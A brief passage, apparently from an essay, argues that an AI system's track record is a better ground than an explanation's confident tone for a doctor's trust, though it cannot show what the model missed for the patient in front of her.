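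A good track record could replace an explanation's confident tone as a reason to trust an answer. It could also help a doctor decide when to slow down and look for herself, but it wouldn't show her what the model had overlooked. If the system is right about 36 patients in 40, she still has to work out whether it is wrong about the patient she is seeing.
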